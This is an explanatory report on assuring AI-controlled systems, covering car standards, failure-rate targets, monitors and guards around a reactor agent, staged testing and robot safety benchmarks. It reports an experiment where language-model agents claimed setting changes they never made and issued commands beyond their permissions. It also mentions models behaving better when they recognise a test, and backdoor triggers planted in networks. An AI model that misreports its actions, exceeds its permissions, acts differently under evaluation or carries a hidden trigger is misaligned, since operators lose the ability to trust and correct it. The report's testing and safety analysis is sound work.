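The regulation does not specify who this driver is. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (May 2026) proposed that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking national differences into account. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the talks, later issued a revision, also titled *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. It keeps that approach and adds that no method is presumed better than another. Manufacturers may combine methods, and must take care in selecting and interpreting any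 data on human drivers. The guidance is still a draft. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as a possible adoption date, so the regulation could take effect about two months before the guidance is adopted.

The guidance describes two kinds of method. One compares the car's response to a situation with that of a reference driver, such as a model of a person who never gets tired or distracted. The other lists behaviours a careful driver would show and checks whether the car shows them. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a version for automated lane-keeping that defines the careful driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. British officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use.

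This freedom suits a technology that differs between manufacturers, but it lets each company choose the comparison in which its own car does best. Two cars could both meet the standard without anyone being able to say which is safer. The approval authority therefore has to question the choice of method as well as the result.

Checking behaviour also has a limit that the British proposal doesn't adequately address. A neural network might handle every situation in an assessment and then fail in a way that no careful person would. This weakens the department's argument that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. The argument is fair for people, because someone who drives well for an hour rarely does something bizarre in the next. Cruise's taxis could have injured fewer people per mile than average drivers and still have failed a comparison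 with a careful driver, who would stop and look for a pedestrian after hitting her. A competent-driver standard is therefore a good test of conduct, but it should be combined with a limit on how often harm occurs.

### Who bears the risk

Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year. Automated cars replace them and kill 40 occupants and 40 pedestrians a year. Total deaths fall by a fifth, so the cars are safer overall than the human drivers were, but the danger to pedestrians has doubled. Pedestrians did not choose to use the cars and get little of the benefit.

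Ordinary road statistics also hide shifts of this kind. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) estimates that the US death rate per mile fell by 3.4 per cent from 2025, yet deaths rose by 14 per cent in California and 18 per cent in Kentucky.

The Department for Transport proposes that self-driving cars should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The EU regulation forbids designers from prioritising the lives of people inside the car over those outside. To apply either rule, an assessor needs separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists, children and disabled people. These take longer to collect than a total for all road users, because each group has fewer accidents.

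### From deaths to failure rates

Engineers specify equipment by how often it may fail, so they have to convert a target for deaths into a target failure rate. The standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels for this. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might be level 1, while an aircraft's electronic flight controls need level 4. Each level has two bands of permitted failure rates, one for safeguards that have to act no more than once a year and one for functions in frequent or constant use.

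| Level | Chance of failure each time the safeguard is needed | Dangerous failures per hour of constant use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The reactor's trip fails once in 100 demands, which puts it at the better end of level 1. The agent makes one dangerous error a year, or about one in 8,760 hours. That is more than ten times too frequent even for level 1, so the agent cannot count as a safety function. If those errors are to cause no more than one runaway in 100,000 years, the safeguards together may fail only once in 100,000 demands, which is the strictest limit of level 4.

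Road deaths are usually counted per mile, so comparing them with the hourly figures requires assuming a speed. At 30 miles an hour, 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles is about 3.6 deaths per 10 million hours. The 2025 rate of 1.10 gives 3.3. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99, which gives 3.0, though the full-year rate may differ. At 60 miles an hour, all these hourly rates double. The EU's suggested target of one death per 10 million hours is about a third of the 2025 American rate at 30 miles an hour.

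The table gives rates of dangerous failures, most of which kill nobody, so a road death rate of 3.3 in 10 million doesn't mean that human drivers perform at level 2. A dangerous failure causes a death only if someone is in the way, every other safeguard fails, and the crash is bad enough to kill. If one dangerous failure in 100 ends in a death, a car could have one every 100,000 hours, which is at the weakest edge of level 1, and still meet the EU's target. The road figure also includes deaths for which the car's own driver was not to blame, such as those of people hit by a drunk driver. An engineer who treats the death rate and the failure rate as the same could therefore ask for far too much reliability or far too little.

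### Two limits for a weapon

The ship's gun might jam and hurt nobody, or it might work exactly as designed and shoot down an airliner that matched its description of a missile. A limit on failures would not cover the loss of the airliner, because the gun would not have failed.

Designers can set a maximum frequency for faults, such as firing without a target or failing to fire at a missile. They cannot limit unlawful harm by counting civilian deaths, because the law of war does not make every civilian death in an attack unlawful. Each attack is also judged on its own facts, so a thousand lawful attacks do not excuse an unlawful one. To limit unlawful harm, designers need to specify for each use where the weapon may fire, what it may fire at, and who must be absent.

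With a single combined score that counted every wrong decision equally, stopping ten more missiles would also make up for shooting down an airliner. Lowering the minimum speed at which the gun treats an object as a missile could have this result, because fewer missiles would get through but more aircraft would be fast enough to be treated as missiles.

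## Building protection that does not depend on the AI

The reactor agent makes one dangerous error a year, and its owner can tolerate one fatal runaway in 100,000 years. To close that gap, the owner can improve the agent or surround it with simpler equipment that keeps its errors from doing harm. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes this as a choice between two perspectives. Under "trustworthiness", engineers train, test and restrict the AI until they are willing to rely on it. Under "dependability", they assume that it will sometimes fail and rely on a guard, a separate system that checks what the AI does and steps in when necessary.

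Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards, because testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates and nobody understands large neural networks well enough to supply the missing evidence. In practice, most designs combine the two perspectives. Even the reactor's owner trusts the agent somewhat, counting on it to make no more than one dangerous error a year.

Some guards need no AI. If a drone is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can detect when it is about to leave and an ordinary autopilot can turn it back. Engineers can confine many robots to a safe area in the same way. They can also change the task so that a simple guard is enough. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on an isolated track does not need sophisticated AI to recognise other road users.

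### What the standards cover

The main international document on the subject is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report numbered TR 5469. It covers three uses of AI, which in the reactor would look like this:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a neural network that decides when to trip the reactor.
- Conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, such as the existing trip and relief valve.
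- AI as a design tool, such as a program that helps engineers write the trip's software.

The text, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), also grades each use of AI by its effect on safety. At level A, the AI is part of a safety-related system. At level B, engineers use the AI only to develop such a system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, engineers have isolated the AI so that it has no effect on the safety function. The reactor agent belongs at level C, because each of its dangerous errors places a demand on the trip.

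A separate scale covers the technology. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, class II needs extra methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. Deep-learning models usually fall into class II or III. Class III models and AI that keeps learning in service are acceptable only at level D. The more completely the owner separates the trip from the agent, the less anyone has to prove about the neural network. The report's general advice is that a design that tolerates a failure is better than an improvement in the AI alone.

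TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will add requirements, with guidance and examples in separate parts. It was still in development in 2026, when the comment period on a committee draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April. The German standards body DIN lists the part containing the requirements as a project in its catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*.

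### Limits, interlocks, stops and monitors

The simplest safeguard is a hard limit on commands. The reactor's ordinary controller can ignore any feed rate from the agent that is above a fixed maximum. But a feed rate that is safe with full cooling may be dangerous with half, so a single maximum has to be low enough for the worst case, which can make the agent useless. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition warns that under tight limits an AI component ends up mimicking the limiter.

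An interlock blocks an action until a condition is met. One interlock could keep the reactor's feed valve shut unless cooling water is flowing. Another could keep it shut whenever the vessel is too cold for the reaction, which would prevent the build-up of unreacted feed that the trip can do little about. Interlocks work well when one or two instruments can measure the condition. On the ship's gun, a mechanical stop can prevent the barrel from pointing at the ship. An interlock that blocks firing at anything transmitting a civil aircraft's identification signal would protect most airliners, but an enemy could imitate the signal.

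An emergency stop puts the machine into its safe state at once. The signal must bypass the agent, ideally through a wire straight to the equipment. Designers also have to choose which parts of the machine it stops. In the reactor, the button should shut off the feed and leave the cooling on. Because there are only four minutes before a runaway, the button can supplement the automatic safeguards but not replace them.

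A run-time monitor is a simpler system that checks the agent's commands during operation and overrides unsafe ones. In the reactor, it would work as follows:

1. The agent proposes a new feed rate and cooling setting.
2. The monitor reads the temperature and pressure, and calculates whether a simple back-up controller could still bring the reactor to a safe state if the command went ahead.
3. If so, the monitor lets the command through.
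4. If not, it disconnects the agent and hands over to the back-up controller, which cuts the feed and turns the cooling up fully.
5. The agent gets control back only after someone has found the cause.

The calculation in the second step matters because a reactor does not respond instantly. Suppose the temperature must stay below 150°C and extra cooling takes two minutes to work. If the temperature is rising by 5 degrees a minute, it will rise another 10 degrees after the handover, so the monitor has to act by 140°C. At 10 degrees a minute, it has to act by 130°C. At a reading of 135°C, the monitor would therefore have a minute left to act in the first case but would already be too late in the second. A real monitor would need a larger margin, because a runaway reaction heats up faster as it continues. Control engineers use a mathematical tool called a barrier function to define the conditions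 from which the back-up controller can always keep the process within its limits.

Bloomfield and Rushby caution that a monitor's checks and takeovers make a system more complicated and can introduce new hazards. A monitor that takes over too readily will also interrupt production, which gives the owner a reason to loosen it.

### Calculating a safe distance

For cars, the best-known rules of this kind are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rules are meant to guarantee that a car never causes a crash, provided that other drivers behave within reasonable limits. No rules can guarantee that it will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it.

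One rule sets the gap to the car in front by considering a bad case. The leading car brakes as hard as it is assumed to be able to. The following car takes a moment to respond, and may even be speeding up during that moment, before it brakes less sharply. The minimum safe gap is the distance the follower travels before it stops, minus the distance the leader travels:

d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2b) − u² / (2c)

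Here v is the follower's speed and u is the leader's. The follower's response time is t, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, and b is the least braking it will then apply. The leader's hardest braking is c. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The follower responds in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time and then brakes at 4 m/s². The leader brakes at 8 m/s².

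- While responding, the follower covers 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 metres and reaches 16 metres per second.
- While braking, it covers 16² / 8 = 32 metres.
- The leader stops in 15² / 16 = 14.06 metres.
- The safe gap is 7.75 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 metres.

At this speed, the gap is about 1.7 seconds of travel, a little less than the two seconds that driving instructors recommend.

If the gap falls below the minimum, the car has its half-second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off while the gap is too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying these rules never hits the one in front. The car starts with a safe gap, and each time the gap becomes too short, it either restores the gap or stops before contact. If several cars are nearby, it works out the limit each one imposes and obeys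 the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

The proof depends on the assumed figures. If the leader can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe gap is 28.5 metres, so a car keeping 25.7 metres could hit it. If rain cuts the follower's braking to 3 m/s², the follower needs a gap of 36.4 metres. A designer could assume that the leader can stop instantly, which gives 39.8 metres, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that traffic could not flow normally under such a rule. They want regulators to set the figures, since the figures determine how badly a car may expect others to drive.

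### Guards that have to see

The formula also assumes that the car has detected the vehicle ahead and measured its distance and speed correctly. In many designs, that information comes from the same AI that guides the driving. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if this AI misses a pedestrian, a guard that relies on it will miss the pedestrian too. A rule against setting off when someone is too close would have kept the Cruise taxi still after its crash, but only if its software had detected the woman underneath.

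Engineers could instead give the guard its own radar and conventional software, connected to an emergency brake. They can verify such a guard, but it is crude. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but completely ineffective against side-on collisions at intersections. A crude guard may also brake hard for something harmless. A guard that uses cameras and neural networks can recognise more dangers, and earlier, but nobody yet knows how to verify it to the same standard. Designers of cars for open roads therefore have to choose between a guard they can verify and one that works well in traffic.

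Adding a second AI vision system helps less than it would if the two systems failed independently. If each system misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the misses are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million. But some scenes are hard for any system. If such scenes make the second system miss just 1 per cent of the pedestrians the first one misses, both will fail about once in a million, 100 times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove that such systems fail independently.

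One proposal borrows from nuclear power stations, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system brings it back when it nears the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the limitation system fails. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system alone, while the limitation system keeps shutdowns rare. In a car, one AI system would drive, a separately built one would detect danger, and a conventional emergency brake would be the last resort. If the driving system detected an empty cardboard box and planned to drive over it, the emergency brake, unable to identify the object, would stop the car abruptly. The second AI system could avoid this by changing lanes earlier.

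This arrangement makes a crude guard more tolerable but doesn't help it detect more. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several conventional guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, such as radar with emergency braking for heavy traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control for motorways. Until designers can cover the main kinds of crash with such guards, a driverless car's safety will depend partly on how well its AI perceives its surroundings.

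### Adding up the reactor's protection

The reactor is easier to protect, because no AI is needed to read a thermometer or a pressure gauge. Its owner can therefore build independent protection layers, meaning safeguards that work even if the agent and every other safeguard have failed. If the trip and the relief valve are independent, their chances of failure multiply:

1 error a year × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 runaways a year

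That is one runaway in 10,000 years, which is ten times too many. The owner could remove the factor of ten in any of three ways:

- Improve the trip so that it fails once in 1,000 demands, the strictest limit of safety integrity level 2.
- Add another independent layer that fails once in 10 demands.
- Improve the agent so that it makes a dangerous error once in ten years.

In theory, the three remedies are equally good. The extra layer is probably the easiest to justify, because it can fail fairly often and still be good enough. A run-time monitor could serve as this layer if it had its own sensors and its own means of cutting the feed. Improving the trip is also practical, since engineers have long experience of how relays and valves fail. Confirming that the agent errs only once in ten years would take decades at one plant, and retraining the agent would put the figure in doubt again.

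A better agent also doesn't prevent runaways that have other causes. Suppose the cooling pump fails once in ten years, and each failure causes a runaway unless a safeguard works. Counting both causes, there would be one runaway in about 91,000 years with the extra layer, and one in 50,000 years with the better agent and no extra layer. Both rates are above the target, so the owner should aim for a rate below it to leave a margin.

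All these figures assume that the trip fails independently of the agent. Suppose instead that a tenth of the agent's errors come from a fouled thermometer that the trip also uses. The trip misses those errors too, so only the relief valve is left:

(0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 1 × 0.01) = 0.00109 runaways a year

Runaways become about eleven times as frequent, occurring once in about 920 years. The table shows how each remedy performs in the two cases, assuming the extra layer does not use the shared thermometer.

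| Remedy | Trip has its own thermometer | Trip shares the agent's thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| None | One runaway in 10,000 years | One in about 920 years |
| Trip fails once in 1,000 demands | One in 100,000 years | One in about 990 years |
| Extra layer fails once in 10 demands | One in 100,000 years | One in about 9,200 years |
| Agent errs once in ten years | One in 100,000 years | One in about 9,200 years |

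With a shared thermometer, buying a better trip achieves almost nothing. A second thermometer would cut the expected loss from £6,540 a year to £600, using the earlier valuation of three deaths at £2 million each, so a £5,000 instrument would pay for itself within a year. Even if only one error in 1,000 came from the shared thermometer, those errors alone would use up the entire tolerable frequency.

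Separate thermometers can still fail together if the same technician calibrates both wrongly or an intruder tampers with both. Over-cooling can cause a similar problem even when every instrument works, because it lets unreacted feed build up. If a tenth of the agent's errors did this, cutting the feed would come too late, and the frequency would again rise about elevenfold. The interlock that stops feed from entering a cold vessel would help, but another thermometer would not.

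### Advice for plant owners

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* applies similar thinking to existing plants. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it on 3 December 2025 with other American security agencies and partners from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes.

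The agencies advise that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. In the reactor, a language model could suggest a feed rate, but it should neither decide when to trip the reactor nor change the trip temperature.

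The guidance does not rule out AI control, but it recommends limiting active control without a person involved, partly because AI may respond too slowly and problems can escalate before operators notice. An agent that acts without approval, like the reactor's, therefore goes beyond what the agencies are comfortable with unless its owner restricts it tightly. The guidance is voluntary, so an owner may choose not to follow it.

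Its failsafe measures are practical. CISA and its partners recommend that owners:

- keep a way to return every AI-controlled process to conventional automation or manual operation;
- decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before the plant switches back;
- define safe operating thresholds or a known good state to which staff can restore the system;
- include AI failures in emergency procedures, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI;
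- make suppliers agree to let the operator disable AI features.

For the reactor, this means that the ordinary controller can still run the process at a conservative feed rate without the agent. The owner has to test this fallback regularly, because one that nobody has used for years may no longer work.

CISA and its partners also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in. This suits software that only gives advice, but an agent that changes set-points from outside the plant's network needs a way in, which an intruder could also use. The owner can run the agent inside the network, or install a gateway that accepts only set-points within fixed limits. Either way, the trip should have no connection to the agent's network, so that an intruder who takes over the agent cannot also switch off the trip.

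## Testing in simulation, on test grounds and in the field

The reactor's safety calculation assumes that the agent errs once a year, that the trip works 99 times in 100, and that a runaway takes four minutes to develop. Engineers have to test these assumptions, starting where mistakes are harmless and moving towards real operation in stages. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, recommends moving to the next stage only when there is evidence that a claim about the system still holds under the added realism and exposure.

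### Five stages

Engineers first replay old data to the agent, giving it an hour of recorded temperatures and pressures, asking what it would do, and comparing its answers with what was happening in the reactor. The second stage is simulation, in which the agent's commands change a simulated reactor, so an early mistake affects the conditions it faces later. Engineers then connect the agent to the plant's real controller, network and automatic shutdown system, while the simulator supplies the sensor readings.

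On a closed test ground, the equipment is real but the danger is small. For example, a car drives round a track among dummies, or a reactor runs on a mixture too dilute for a runaway reaction. In a supervised field trial, the agent does its real job within narrow limits, and a trained person can take over.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it misses | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
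| Replayed data | Misread instruments and wrong diagnoses in events that really happened | The effects of the agent's own commands | The agent recommends a dangerous set-point or overlooks a hazard in the record |
| Simulation | Chains of errors, and situations too rare or deadly to stage | Anything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong | The safeguards fail to prevent a runaway, or the simulator does not match the real reactor |
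| Real hardware, simulated surroundings | Slow commands, lost messages, and faulty connections between agent, controller and trip | Real heat, chemistry and wear | The trip cuts the feed too late |
| Closed test ground | Sticking valves, fouled thermometers, slipping tyres | The variety of full production or public roads | A safeguard fails, or the results differ from the simulator's by more than the agreed margin |
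| Supervised field trial | Conditions nobody thought to test, and how staff use the agent | Rare accidents, and what would have happened if nobody had stepped in | The trip or the supervisor has to prevent harm, and engineers have not yet found and fixed the cause |

Engineers should write the stopping rules before testing starts, because a failure is easy to explain away after months of work. When the agent fails, they add the failure to the simulated scenarios, correct the agent and repeat the earlier stages, since the correction may have broken something else.

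Replay can mislead because the agent's actions don't affect the recorded events. Suppose an operator raised the cooling at 10.05 and the temperature fell. If the agent would have waited until 10.08, the recording still shows the temperature falling, and the delay seems harmless.

A field trial without incidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an agent makes one dangerous error a year, a month's trial would probably end before the first one. Working out how many incident-free hours or miles would be enough requires statistics. A trial may also go well because the supervisor was unusually careful or the agent had only easy work.

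### Choosing scenarios and injecting faults

Testers take their first scenarios from the hazard analysis, turning each harmful command it identifies into a test. For example, they might raise the feed and check whether the agent raises the cooling in time. They draw more scenarios from plant records and accident reports. For robots, *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) describes 66 hand-built scenarios. Some add an object or area that makes an ordinary task dangerous without changing the task itself. The benchmark also covers contradictory instructions, changes in lighting and partly hidden objects.

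People cannot work through every combination of test conditions by hand. Ten conditions with five settings each give almost 10 million combinations, and a random sample of a few thousand could easily miss a group of dangerous ones. A search program can find such groups faster. Suppose a simulated batch peaks at 138°C. The program makes the cooling water slightly warmer and runs the batch again. If the peak rises to 141°C, the program keeps that change and tries another, continuing until a batch exceeds the 150°C limit.

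The share of these runs that fail does not show how often the agent would fail in service, because the program was searching for failures. It may also find the same failure many times. A thousand runaways that all start with warm cooling water amount to one finding, so engineers should group failures by cause before they count them.

Fault injection means breaking something on purpose to see how the rest of the system copes. Engineers can bias a sensor, delay a message, slow a processor, weaken a motor or cut the network. One test of the simulated reactor might go like this:

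1. Run the reactor normally at 120°C.
2. Freeze the agent's thermometer at 120°C and halve the cooling.
3. Record whether the agent notices that the reading has stopped changing or disagrees with a second thermometer.
4. Record when the trip cuts the feed, and how much of the four minutes is left.
5. Repeat the run with the trip disabled, to see whether the relief valve is enough.

When a test includes a fault, engineers should record separately whether the agent detected it and whether the system stayed safe, because a safety trip may have kept the system safe even though the agent missed the fault. They also need to run tests without faults to count how often the safeguards activate unnecessarily.

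### Checking the simulator against reality

A simulator can be wrong in ways that make an agent look safe. Feng and colleagues list some common simplifications: sensors stay calibrated, delays are constant, motors respond exactly as commanded, and contact between objects follows simplified physics. Simulators also reset between runs, so a glass that a robot breaks in one run is whole again at the start of the next. Testers who count a reset as a recovery will overstate how well the robot copes with its mistakes.

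Engineers can check the reactor's simulator by making a small, safe change to the real reactor, such as increasing the cooling by 10 per cent, and making the same change in the simulator. They then compare the two temperature curves, using only measurements that were not used to build the simulator.

The comparison should focus on whatever the safety claim depends on. For example, the run-time monitor's 140°C threshold assumed that extra cooling takes two minutes to work. If it takes three, a temperature rising by 5°C a minute will reach 155°C, above the limit. The monitor would still have passed every simulated test, and realistic graphics would not have revealed the error.

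Nobody can check the simulator against a real runaway in the full-sized vessel. Engineers can measure in a laboratory how a few grams of the mixture heat up, but must calculate what would happen at full scale. The simulator's predictions are therefore least certain in the most dangerous conditions, and the owner should allow a wider safety margin there. Evonik's million simulated scenarios have the same limitation where they represent states its plants have never been in.

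### Long tasks and repeated runs

Robots and language-model agents often have to complete many steps in a row, and a score for single steps can then mislead. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. Its chance of completing a 50-step task is:

0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605, or about 60 per cent

To complete the task 99 per cent of the time, the agent would have to get 99.98 per cent of steps right, which means failing about once in 5,000 steps.

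The calculation understates the success rate of an agent that corrects its own mistakes. If the agent repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 goes wrong for good, and it completes the task 95 per cent of the time. But some physical mistakes, such as dropping an egg, can't be repaired. Testers therefore need to run whole tasks and record which errors the agent recovers from.

A language model may also respond differently each time it gets the same task, so one successful run is not enough to show that it is reliable. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) separates three kinds of test: repeating a task exactly, rewording the instruction without changing its meaning, and making the agent's tools fail while it works.

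Repeating a test shows whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and fails at random would succeed eight times in a row only 43 per cent of the time. If an agent with the same success rate always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails at the tenth, engineers could exclude that task from its operating domain. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) reports tests of 15 models in which two years of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Models that were much more accurate still gave inconsistent results across runs and were sensitive to rewording. Newer models may do better.

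Physical agents also need tests with stale or conflicting sensor readings. A stale reading might show the reactor's temperature from five minutes earlier, and a runaway develops in less time than that. Conflicting readings might come from two thermometers that disagree by 20 degrees. In either case, the agent has left its operating limits, and testers check that the plant responds as planned. Testers can also delay a robot's camera images or make its camera and force sensor disagree. Feng and colleagues note that testing each kind of input alone reveals little about how a model resolves conflicts between them.

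### Scoring plans, actions and safety separately

*OperAItor* (2026), a study of agents for chemical plants, points out that an agent may identify a fault correctly yet recommend an action that hastens an automatic trip. For example, the reactor agent might recognise that cooling is weak and add cold feed, which would cool the vessel briefly but also supply more material to react.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a separate program check each of the agent's recommendations against rules or a simulation before it reaches the plant. Testers should score the agent alone and then together with this checker, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the agent made good decisions or the checker blocked its bad ones.

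In a Korean experiment reported in *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested language-model agents on a real air-handling plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. They first replayed nine tasks from the plant's records with four models. The agents avoided the most tempting mistake in about 60 per cent of trials when given only the names, units and quality flags of the readings, and in 80 per cent with a written description of the plant and lessons from past incidents.

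Joo and Kim then let agents change settings on the live plant in 14 runs, with these results:

- **Outcome:** the agents brought the humidity or temperature into the target range in 12 runs.
- **Commands:** a separate safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen concerned a setting that the agent had no permission to change, and the other ten exceeded limits on how far a setting could move.
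- **Reports:** in at least four runs, the agent reported changes that it had not made. In one, it issued no command for more than three hours while reporting five changes.

A score based only on the outcome would be 86 per cent and would omit the other two results. The agents refused partly because Joo and Kim did not tell them which setting they could change. The false reports are more worrying, since an operator might rely on them. Both runs that missed the target began with the chamber unusually warm after other people's experiments. A simulator that resets to the same state before every run would not reproduce that starting condition.

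Some models also recognise when they are being tested, as the blogger cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, so an agent may behave better in a test than in service.

### Robot safety benchmarks

Many robot benchmarks count only completed tasks, so a robot that knocks over a vase while putting away a cup scores the same as one that doesn't. Newer benchmarks also score safety, but they differ from each other in what they measure.

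*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures safe movement by adding safety limits to existing simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks, without changing the tasks. A run counts as unsafe if, for example, the arm presses on furniture with more than 200 newtons (about the weight of 20 kilograms), moves a neighbouring object more than 5 millimetres, or tilts a carried object by more than 15 degrees. The limits apply only where they make sense; a bottle, for example, has to tilt to go into a wine rack.

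One study tested 24 vision-language-action models. Of the 18 tested on tabletop tasks, 15 completed more than 90 per cent of them, but each of those 15 broke a safety limit in 18 to 28 per cent of runs. On kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 per cent of successful runs broke a limit, depending on the model. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed the most kitchen tasks, at 82 per cent, but ranked sixth of nine for safety.

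These figures do not measure injuries, because the simulations contain no people and nudging a salt shaker by 6 millimetres can count as a violation. The simulator also smooths out brief impacts, so its forces are approximate. In one kitchen task, every successful run by every model broke a limit, which suggests a problem with the task or the limit. But in a small trial on a real robot arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were also unsafe. Some of the unsafe movement was avoidable. When Fan and colleagues trained one model to prefer safe successes to unsafe ones, its share of safe runs rose from 85 to 91 per cent and its success rate fell by less than one percentage point.

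A robot can also move safely but still leave a hazard behind, such as a pan on a lit stove. *SafeStage* (2026) therefore scores 97 tasks for hazards before, during and after the movement.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots refuse dangerous orders. It paired safe and dangerous tasks that need similar movements, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. If a robot can do the safe task but fails at the dangerous one, clumsiness is a less likely explanation. The scoring also records how far the robot gets, since a robot that carries the object to the socket and then drops it has failed the task without refusing it.

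Chen and colleagues trained four models on safe tasks only. As the models got better at these, they also carried out more dangerous tasks, and the same thing happened on a real robot arm. Adding examples of refusal to the training did not reliably fix this. When the safe and dangerous versions of a task looked or sounded alike, the model relied on superficial patterns to tell them apart.

A third ability is recognising hazards and planning around them. Feng and colleagues describe LABSHIELD, a 2026 benchmark for laboratory work. The safety performance of general-purpose models on it fell by an average of 32 per cent in high-risk situations such as handling chemical reagents. Good results on household tasks are therefore weak evidence that a model would recognise danger in a chemical plant.

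### Testing weapons against an opponent

A Pentagon directive calls for tests of autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, including "potential adversary action", as the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) notes. Adversary action is difficult to reproduce because opponents adapt. A navy can test a ship's gun against drones that fly low and fast like missiles, but an enemy might also use decoys, jam the radar or imitate an airliner's identification signal. A "red team" of people playing the enemy should therefore see the result of each trial and use it to plan the next attack. The results depend on the team's skill, so success against a weak team is little evidence that the gun would work against a capable enemy.

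An enemy may also have tampered with the AI before testing began. In a backdoor attack, someone alters the training data so that the network behaves normally until its input contains a chosen pattern, called a trigger. Testers cannot try every trigger, because even a 10-by-10 grid of black or white squares allows more than a million trillion trillion patterns. The National Academies suggest that testers plant a simulated backdoor, set it off and check whether a run-time monitor detects the failure. This tests the monitor but cannot rule out other backdoors in the network.

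Cummings (2026) argues in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* that real-world testing of self-driving cars was essential for finding hidden failures, and that relying on simulation alone for weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights. She urges governments to invest in physical test ranges for AI. A range for the ship's gun needs empty sea and airspace, fast targets and permission to jam radio signals, so a navy might manage dozens of live trials while a simulator runs millions. The navy should use many of its live trials to repeat the most damaging simulated attacks, which would test both the gun and the simulator.

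## How much operating experience is needed to show safety

A trial without incidents is good evidence of safety only if it lasts long enough, and a short formula gives the length needed.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent makes dangerous errors at random, at an average rate of r a year. The chance that it gets through n years without one is e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. After a long run without errors, a high value of r becomes hard to believe. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would have produced such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The limit is the rate at which:

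e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

After n units of exposure without an event, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the event rate is about 3/n. The unit can be a year, a mile or an occasion when a safeguard has to work.

| Claim | Exposure needed without a single event |
|---|---|
| The reactor agent errs less than once in 10 years | 30 reactor-years |
| The trip fails less than once in 100 demands | 300 demands |
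| A car kills fewer than 1.09 people per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| The reactor has less than one fatal runaway in 100,000 years | 300,000 reactor-years |
| A flight-control system fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

An agent that erred only once in ten years was one of the three remedies that would bring the reactor within its target. Showing that an agent meets this standard takes 30 reactor-years without an error, which thirty plants running the same agent could collect in one year. An agent that errs once in ten years on average has a 5 per cent chance of completing 30 reactor-years without an error, and one that errs once in 43 years has a 50 per cent chance. One error raises the requirement to 47 reactor-years, and a second raises it to 63.

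The rule also depends on three assumptions:

- **The agent stays the same.** If engineers retrain it after year 12, the first 12 years describe a different agent.
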